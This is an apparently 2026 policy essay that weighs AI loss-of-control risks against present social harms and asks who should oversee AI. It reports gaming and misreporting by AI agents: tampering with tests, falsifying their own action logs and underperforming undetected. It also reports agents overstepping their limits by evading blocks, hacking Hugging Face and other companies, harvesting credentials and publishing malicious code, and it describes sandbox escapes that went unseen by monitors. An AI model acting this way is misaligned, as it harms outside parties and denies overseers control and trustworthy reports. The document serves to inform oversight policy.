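The argument begins with how developers train models. A model receives a reward when it scores well on a task, and training strengthens whatever produced the score. If a programming model gets full marks whenever its code passes ten tests, it can get the same reward by tampering with the tests as by fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer who fails to notice it may unintentionally train a model to pursue high scores by any means. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports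 that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

More capable models are harder to supervise. One person can't check a week's work by a thousand agents, so developers use other models as monitors, which can make mistakes. More capable models are also more likely to recognise a test, and they may behave well only while it lasts.

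Developers use AI to speed up AI research, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). That leaves people less time to find a fault in one model before the next arrives. A faulty model could also pass on its fault if it writes training tasks for its successor, because those tasks influence what the successor learns.

Finally, some failures would be permanent. A carmaker can recall a car after the first accidents, but nobody could fix the problem by releasing a new version if a model had already copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, or had gained control of the systems people would need to stop it. Precautions would therefore have to be in place before there was proof they were needed.

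None of this establishes how likely a disaster is, and the numbers people give are opinions. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, telling an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. (Alignment means getting a model to act reliably as its developer intends, including staying within its limits.) Both men know the technology well, but people who were already worried are more likely to choose this work, and there have been no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Even an overseer who thought Hubinger's figure ten times too high could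 still give this risk a large share of its attention.

### The sceptics' reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, disagree with this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They distinguish a system's ability from its power. They argue that companies will want to see AI work reliably on less important tasks before putting it in charge of important ones, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail early, before it can do much harm.

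Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that safety depends on getting a model's aims right. Engineers already know how to contain unreliable components by limiting their permissions, monitoring them and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor would work on making society resilient to failures. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may develop AI, partly because these would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

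Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several forecasters who expect much faster change. The two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that auditing and incident reporting help, and that governments should watch for AI research that accelerates in secret. Both pieces appeared before the incidents of 2026, which tested the sceptics' confidence in ordinary engineering.

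### What the models did

The Hugging Face hack grew out of behaviour that began in training. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models, and agents that should have worked alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a resulting outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

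Three outside investigators then reconstructed the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

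Within hours the agents had worked out the answers they needed to hand in, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary. Several agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Others studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

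The discovery of OpenAI's cases led Anthropic to look for its own. It searched about 141,000 old test runs and found three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, from January, but found nothing as bad or worse. In the most serious case, Anthropic reported, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records.

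*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an incident at the institute in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models had also taken unauthorised actions.

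| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents found a way round the block | A setup error left it open | The institute allowed it for the test |
| How staff found out | Security alert on 19 July | Searches of old transcripts in July and August | The institute noticed in July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an attack | 30 July; the fourth case in September | 4 August |

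Less is public about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

### Loss of control or careless testing?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the main failure in these cases was poor containment and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. The models were in hacking exercises with their usual safeguards off. OpenAI had seen warning signs six weeks earlier, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its contractor's test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*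 (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests for about two months and resumed most of its work only after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

Poor containment explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that this was misalignment.

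The British institute independently reached a similar conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models do better but are still not safe. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two successors did so about 30% of the time.

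Misbehaviour also happens outside hacking tests. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined agents at work inside four companies and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In some, agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks.

The Hugging Face hack was a loss of control, though a temporary one that careless testing made possible. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for eleven days before the alert, and the company then began shutting them down. The investigations do not show a model trying to escape permanently. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting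 credentials and access for the group. This behavior deserves more attention than the cheating, because access to other people's computers is useful for almost any aim a model might have.

The tighter permissions and better monitoring that the sceptics propose would probably have prevented most of this. Their prediction that companies will extend trust slowly looks weaker, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with reduced safeguards, on a system that earlier agents had already abused.

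It is less clear how far the cases support the argument about training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is close to what Christiano fears, but it comes from OpenAI's own analysis. METR's investigators did not examine the training incidents. They spent only six days on site and relied on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its own training and could not find one.

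### Monitors that catch less

Developers usually monitor an agent by having another model read its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because so much of this reasoning was explicit. But on 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

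*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the study's detailed results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses any steps the model doesn't write down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

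In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

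The study does not show how often models hide things without being told to. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own. Developers have reported similar results. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that, when researchers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

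Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

### What the overseer would need

If loss of control comes first, the overseer needs access to models long before release. A check before public release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. Even that could be too late, since OpenAI traced the first note between agents to 12 May, when the model was still in training.

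An overseer would therefore have to watch training as it happens, or at least make sure the company does, which is a much bigger job than running tests before each launch. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have let inside can do some of it, for as long as the companies agree. The overseer would also need secure facilities, since the British incident showed that a government tester can lose control of a model too.

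The most contentious demand is for power over the pace of development. If a developer's models improve faster than its ability to supervise them, better reporting will reveal the problem but not fix it. Both companies accept part of this demand. OpenAI wants to pace capabilities "when needed", and Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing. Since no company wants to slow down alone, government would probably have to coordinate them.

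### SAFE and the proposed ban

SAFE is the most detailed current attempt to write such a power into law. Hashim and colleagues describe the limits it would allow on the pace of development. These limits would support its testing of models before companies use them internally. Suppose evaluators need two months to examine a model, and AI agents cut the time a company needs to build the next one from six months to six weeks. Without a limit, the company would start using each new model before anyone had finished examining the last. A limit could make the company wait, so that people could still judge each model before it was used.

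The hard part is deciding what to limit. A regulator can check how much computing power a company uses for training, but a better method can produce a more capable model with the same amount. Tests measure capability more directly, but a model may recognise the test and underperform. A regulator would probably need several measures, and developers would dispute all of them. Slowing frontier development also delays useful products, including the tools that defenders use to repair software.

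Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to its summary, their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill on 3 September, but its support in Congress was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

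The definition is the bill's main weakness. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models on sale today may already fit that description, and the magazine Reason complained in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. A second definition, AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear. But nobody can safely test for it, and a developer might not know that it had broken the law until it was too late. The pause also has no fixed end, so it would last longer if Congress neglected to fund the agency.

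A narrower rule, such as a ban on recursive self-improvement, might be easier to apply. In November, Casar named such a ban as a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. A regulator would still have to distinguish an AI system that improves its successor from an engineer who uses AI to write code, and most research at frontier companies now falls between the two.

### Why some want an international agreement

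Some people who put loss of control first think that no national body is enough, for two reasons. Even the strictest of these laws, if Congress passed it, could stop a company in California but not one in Beijing, and a model that escaped from a Chinese data centre could attack American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones. An American pause might also let a less careful developer take the lead.

Some industry leaders' support for slowing down depends on what other countries do. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. It also says that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. This condition is reasonable, but it is also convenient because a company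 can endorse a pause that it never expects to happen.

The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, partly through export controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a more detailed proposal in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

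Each side would need to know that the other was complying. Large training runs are fairly hard to hide. Ten thousand fast chips could train a frontier model within months, and at about a kilowatt each, they would use as much electricity as several thousand homes. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and look for undeclared sites.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, though. The same data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn commercial or military secrets. Research is even harder to verify, because a few people with a modest number of chips can discover a better training method. If such discoveries halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed cap and build a model that would once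 have needed eight times as much computing. Members of any agreement would therefore have to approve a lower cap regularly.

The United States and China have begun to talk but are far from anything like this. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its own account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

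The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If a swarm of American test agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for a government attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. The call wouldn't require either country to trust the other's inspectors. But American officials would first have to know that American agents were responsible, and OpenAI took about nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

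## The view that social harms should come first

People who put social harms first say they already have proof of them, while those who put loss of control first want precautions before there is proof of the danger. In June 2026 more than 130 unions, consumer advocates and other groups sent congressional leaders a letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which listed harms "already in the record". It said that chatbots had held sexualised conversations with children and pushed minors toward suicide, that people had used image generators to make deepfakes of thousands of women and girls, and that AI was producing biased results in hiring and medical care. Demand Progress organised the letter and announced it in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, the Service Employees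 International Union, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

### The argument from present harm

These groups start with people who can say what happened to them. A parent can read the messages a chatbot sent to a child, and a rejected job applicant can ask a court for the employer's records. A regulator can also learn from its mistakes by counting complaints before and after a new rule, which nobody can do with an AI takeover.

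Sacha Haworth, director of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said in the group's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) that AI products were already killing people and discriminating against vulnerable communities. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, asked House members to leave states free to protect workers. Its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for workers to have a say while companies develop the technology, as well as in collective bargaining.

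The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats AI mainly as a way of concentrating power in a few large companies. On this view, even a model that always follows its instructions could do great harm, because the public cannot hold the company that controls it to account.

Many people who hold this view also think that talk of catastrophe delays remedies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature similarly asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

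An executive's warning can be true whatever the motive for it, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to make his own warning. But legislators have limited time and agencies have limited staff, so attention to one danger could delay work on another even if everyone is sincere.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so concern about ChatGPT's alleged harms extends beyond the left.

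The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led people to trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had shared with it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

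OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before then. But Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

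No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people about safety, without proving that its product caused a particular death. A bereaved family suing for damages usually has to prove cause, which is much harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have been in danger without a chatbot, so the number of deaths among users cannot show how many of those deaths ChatGPT contributed to. A transcript is better evidence, particularly if it shows that the chatbot told someone to keep a plan secret.

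In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of them, killed himself. She also sued Google. CNN reported in January 2026 that both companies had agreed to settle this and similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Futurism. In early December the company said a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. Families who sue over past harm may have to share what is left with other creditors.

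### Companions and loneliness

Surveys cover far more people than lawsuits do, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. They might have turned to chatbots because they were lonely, or spent less time with people because of chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new town, might have led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not distinguish between such explanations.

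The survey's results are also partly reassuring. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others had used an AI companion, more than three-quarters of companion users would still have had such a friendship.

Other research suggests that the effect depends on how long people use a companion. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review published by a company with its own app, describes short experiments in which a chatbot session relieved loneliness roughly as well as a conversation with another person. A study that followed more than 2,000 adults for a year found that heavy users tended to become lonelier, and that lonely people tended to use chatbots more. If both findings hold, a chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness briefly but worsen it over a year. The best way to check would be a trial that randomly assigned people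 to months of use or none. For now, the evidence supports limits on heavy use better than it supports a ban for everyone.

### Work and discrimination

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* reports that employment has started to decline among younger workers in fields exposed to AI. Some of these fields, including software, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, so AI is probably not the only cause.

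Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in a typical month. The count depends on what companies choose to say, and an executive may blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling. Connecticut's new rule on mass layoffs will produce better records, but it also relies on what employers say. The count also misses jobs that companies never advertise. HRD America reported that unemployment was only 4.0% in November but that hiring had stalled, which most hurts people looking for their first job.

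Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In June, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists, of whom eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a warning about AI, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Unions also worry about harm to people who keep their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) warns that employers' use of AI may expose workers to discrimination and weaken their rights.

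The evidence of causation is stronger for discrimination, though the examples in the 130-group letter are old and do not involve frontier models. One is a 2019 study in Science by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's predictions and the patients' records. The letter's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it biased against women.

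### Training, product design and use

Many of these harms depend on decisions a company makes after training a model. Suppose it uses the same model in two products. The first helps programmers, who ask a question and leave. The second is a companion with a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations, and it messages users who have been away for a day. The two products pose very different risks to a lonely 14-year-old, but a rule on training would treat them alike.

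The states' recent settlement with Meta over social media is mostly about product design. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to restrict teenagers' access at night, limit their daily use and notifications, verify ages and accept an independent auditor. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion but admitted no wrongdoing. A chatbot company could adopt all of these measures without retraining a model.

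ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) disagrees about where to apply the remedy. It argues that the core safety work happens in training, and that a company building a product on someone else's model cannot fix that model if it is dangerous or biased. The 130-group letter makes the same argument. It cites critics of AB 1064, a California bill to keep risky companion chatbots away from children, who complained that companies would have to change how they train their models.

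ARI is right that a break reminder will do little for a deluded user if the model keeps agreeing with him. It goes too far in calling training the only remedy, because a company can protect children by keeping them out of an adult product. In most cases, the harm has more than one source:

| Harm | Decision in development | Decision in product design or use | Who can already act |
|---|---|---|---|
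| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Training that rewards agreeable answers | Weak age checks; features that prolong conversations | State attorneys general; courts |
| Hiring software rejects older applicants | Learning from an employer's past choices | The employer's cut-off score | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; state civil rights agencies |
| A hospital algorithm underrates some patients' needs | Predicting cost instead of illness | Relying on the score without checking it | Health regulators; courts |
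| Sexual deepfakes | Training that makes such images possible | An app that accepts photos of real people | Prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission |
| Lost work | Building a model to do a particular job | The employer's decision to cut staff | Labour departments; unions, through bargaining |

The overseers in the last column already deal with these harms routinely. An employment regulator can compare the applicants a company accepts with those it rejects, whether a person or a program made the choice. Attorneys general can demand a company's internal documents. None of them needs classified intelligence, and most don't need to know how many operations went into training a model.

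The letter from 130 groups leaves out the Federal Trade Commission when it calls the states the only enforcers in the country doing anything to protect the public from AI. The commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, although an inquiry alone doesn't give anyone a remedy.

### Existing law and late remedies

Critics say existing law already covers much of this, and the suits against OpenAI support them, since the eight states that sued in October rely on ordinary consumer protection statutes. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears a patchwork of laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation. Ambrose would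 rely on transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and opposes age verification and blanket bans.

Existing law helps people less when they cannot find out what happened. ARI notes that few companies design an AI system to discriminate, so victims can rarely prove intent, and that evidence of unequal treatment may exist only in the developer's records. Federal law also lets workers challenge a practice with unequal effects, whatever its intent, but President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination but replaced it with a narrower one before the broad law took effect.

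Lawsuits are also slow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026, when a child who was 14 at the start was about 17. Clear legal duties, set in advance, would protect children sooner. They would also help careful companies, which now have to guess what a court will find deceptive years later.

A more serious objection is that compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a teenager's suicide or, on a much larger scale, the deaths from an engineered virus. Social harms are a sensible place to start because they are easy to count, but an agency that acts only on what it can count will act too late on the rarest and worst dangers.

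Experts do not agree on an order either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. No risk was chosen by a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, ahead of centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The experts do share some concerns, since random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

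### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harm?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of the distraction claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments in 2024, participants rated the dangers of AI after reading either no headlines or five headlines about its existential risk, immediate harms or benefits.

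In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

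*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because participants read five headlines once rather than three years of news, and they were not deciding what a committee should debate or a foundation should fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

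Legislatures' actions are more informative, and much of what they have done suggests that they can address both social harms and catastrophic risks. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Congress has enacted no frontier AI law, but in 2025 it addressed a social harm by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

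Some advocates also work on both social harms and catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk, signed the workers' letter to Congress. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from companion apps. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) describes a group that wants to prevent catastrophic risk and make products safer for their users. The lawsuits also combine the two concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

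The best evidence for the distraction claim is June's draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered new federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for suspending state laws on how companies develop models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains that states would have kept their laws on the use of AI, including civil rights and labour laws. But in the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), Haworth objected that companies could still call a chatbot law a rule on development and challenge it in court. The group's poll of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district found that 58% opposed weakening California's chatbot laws and 56% opposed weakening its catastrophic-risk laws. An advocacy group's poll should be treated with some caution, but these voters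 apparently did not want to give up one kind of protection to get the other.

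## Does the choice of risk decide who should oversee?

The Great American AI Act would have assigned catastrophic risk to a federal agency and let states keep their laws on how people use AI. Many people in the dispute also match overseers to risks. Those who fear cyberattacks tend to want the NSA involved, and those who worry about chatbots tend to defend state attorneys general. The choice of risk narrows down who should test models and who should be able to stop them, but it doesn't settle which of several national bodies should do this.

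### The matching principle

Economists who study federalism have a rule, often called the matching principle, for dividing work between levels of government. According to Resources' *Thinking about Environmental Federalism*, the smallest jurisdiction that contains a public service's costs and benefits should be responsible for it. A town can choose its own street lights, because hardly anyone outside it pays for or benefits from them. A river that carries pollution through four states needs a larger authority.

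The law article *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* explains that regulators tend to ignore harm outside their borders, so they misjudge whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution would cost a Californian developer $200 million and spare Americans $1 billion in expected damage from cyberattacks, spread evenly across the population. Californians are about 12% of the population, so they would get about $120 million of the benefit. An official who counted only the effects on Californians would reject the precaution, although the country would gain $800 million. California did pass SB 53, which also benefits people elsewhere, but publishing the documents it requires costs developers far less than $200 million.

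Cyberattacks and escaped models can cross every border, so the principle strictly calls for a world authority. No such authority has power over AI developers, so national governments and agreements between them are the nearest match. The answer is less clear for social harms. If an employer's software rejects older applicants in Ohio, most of the harm falls in Ohio, and the state can make the employer stop. But if Ohio made the developer retrain the model, the product would change for the whole country.

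The principle only picks a level of government. The Commerce Department, the NSA and a licensed auditor all work nationally, so four further tests are useful:

- **Can anyone undo the harm?** Courts mostly act afterwards. They can order a thief to return money, but preventing a death takes someone who can act in advance.
- **Is the evidence secret?** An overseer needs security clearances to see classified evidence, and a legal right of access to see a company's private records.
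- **Is expertise scarce?** If only 100 people in the country could test models for biological dangers, they would make one strong national team or fifty state teams of two.
- **Does the harm vary by place?** If it does, local officials may understand it better, and voters in different states may reasonably want different rules.

| Test | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do costs and benefits fall? | Often across state and national borders | Potentially everywhere | Often on people in one place, though companies sell the same product nationally |
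| Can anyone undo the harm? | Some thefts, but not deaths or the release of a virus | A small break-in, but perhaps not a lasting escape | Some lost pay or unfair decisions, but not a suicide |
| Is the evidence secret? | Often classified | Mostly in developers' private records | Mostly in records that courts can demand |
| Is expertise scarce? | Yes, especially in biology and advanced hacking | Yes, and much of it is inside the companies | Less so; regulators already handle similar cases |
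| Does the harm vary by place? | Little | Very little | Considerably, with local jobs, schools and laws |
| Best fit | A national body with access to intelligence | A national body with access to training and internal use, plus international agreements | States and existing federal regulators, with national help on model training |

The tests don't all favour the same body, even for a single risk. The NSA's intelligence about attackers makes it valuable against misuse, but it has no special knowledge of viruses. It has less to offer on loss of control, where most of the evidence is in training records. Suicides are a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone for social harm, since these come only after the harm, but a state legislature can set duties in advance as well as Congress can.

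States could also share expertise without giving up their own authority. A national laboratory could test each model once and send the results to every state, and state attorneys general would still decide whether to sue.

### How a definition sets priorities

Legislators seldom rank the risks openly, but their definitions do much of the ranking. In the FRONTIER Act, the safety frameworks, the private assessments and the emergency orders all depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging more than $1 billion of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of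 the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
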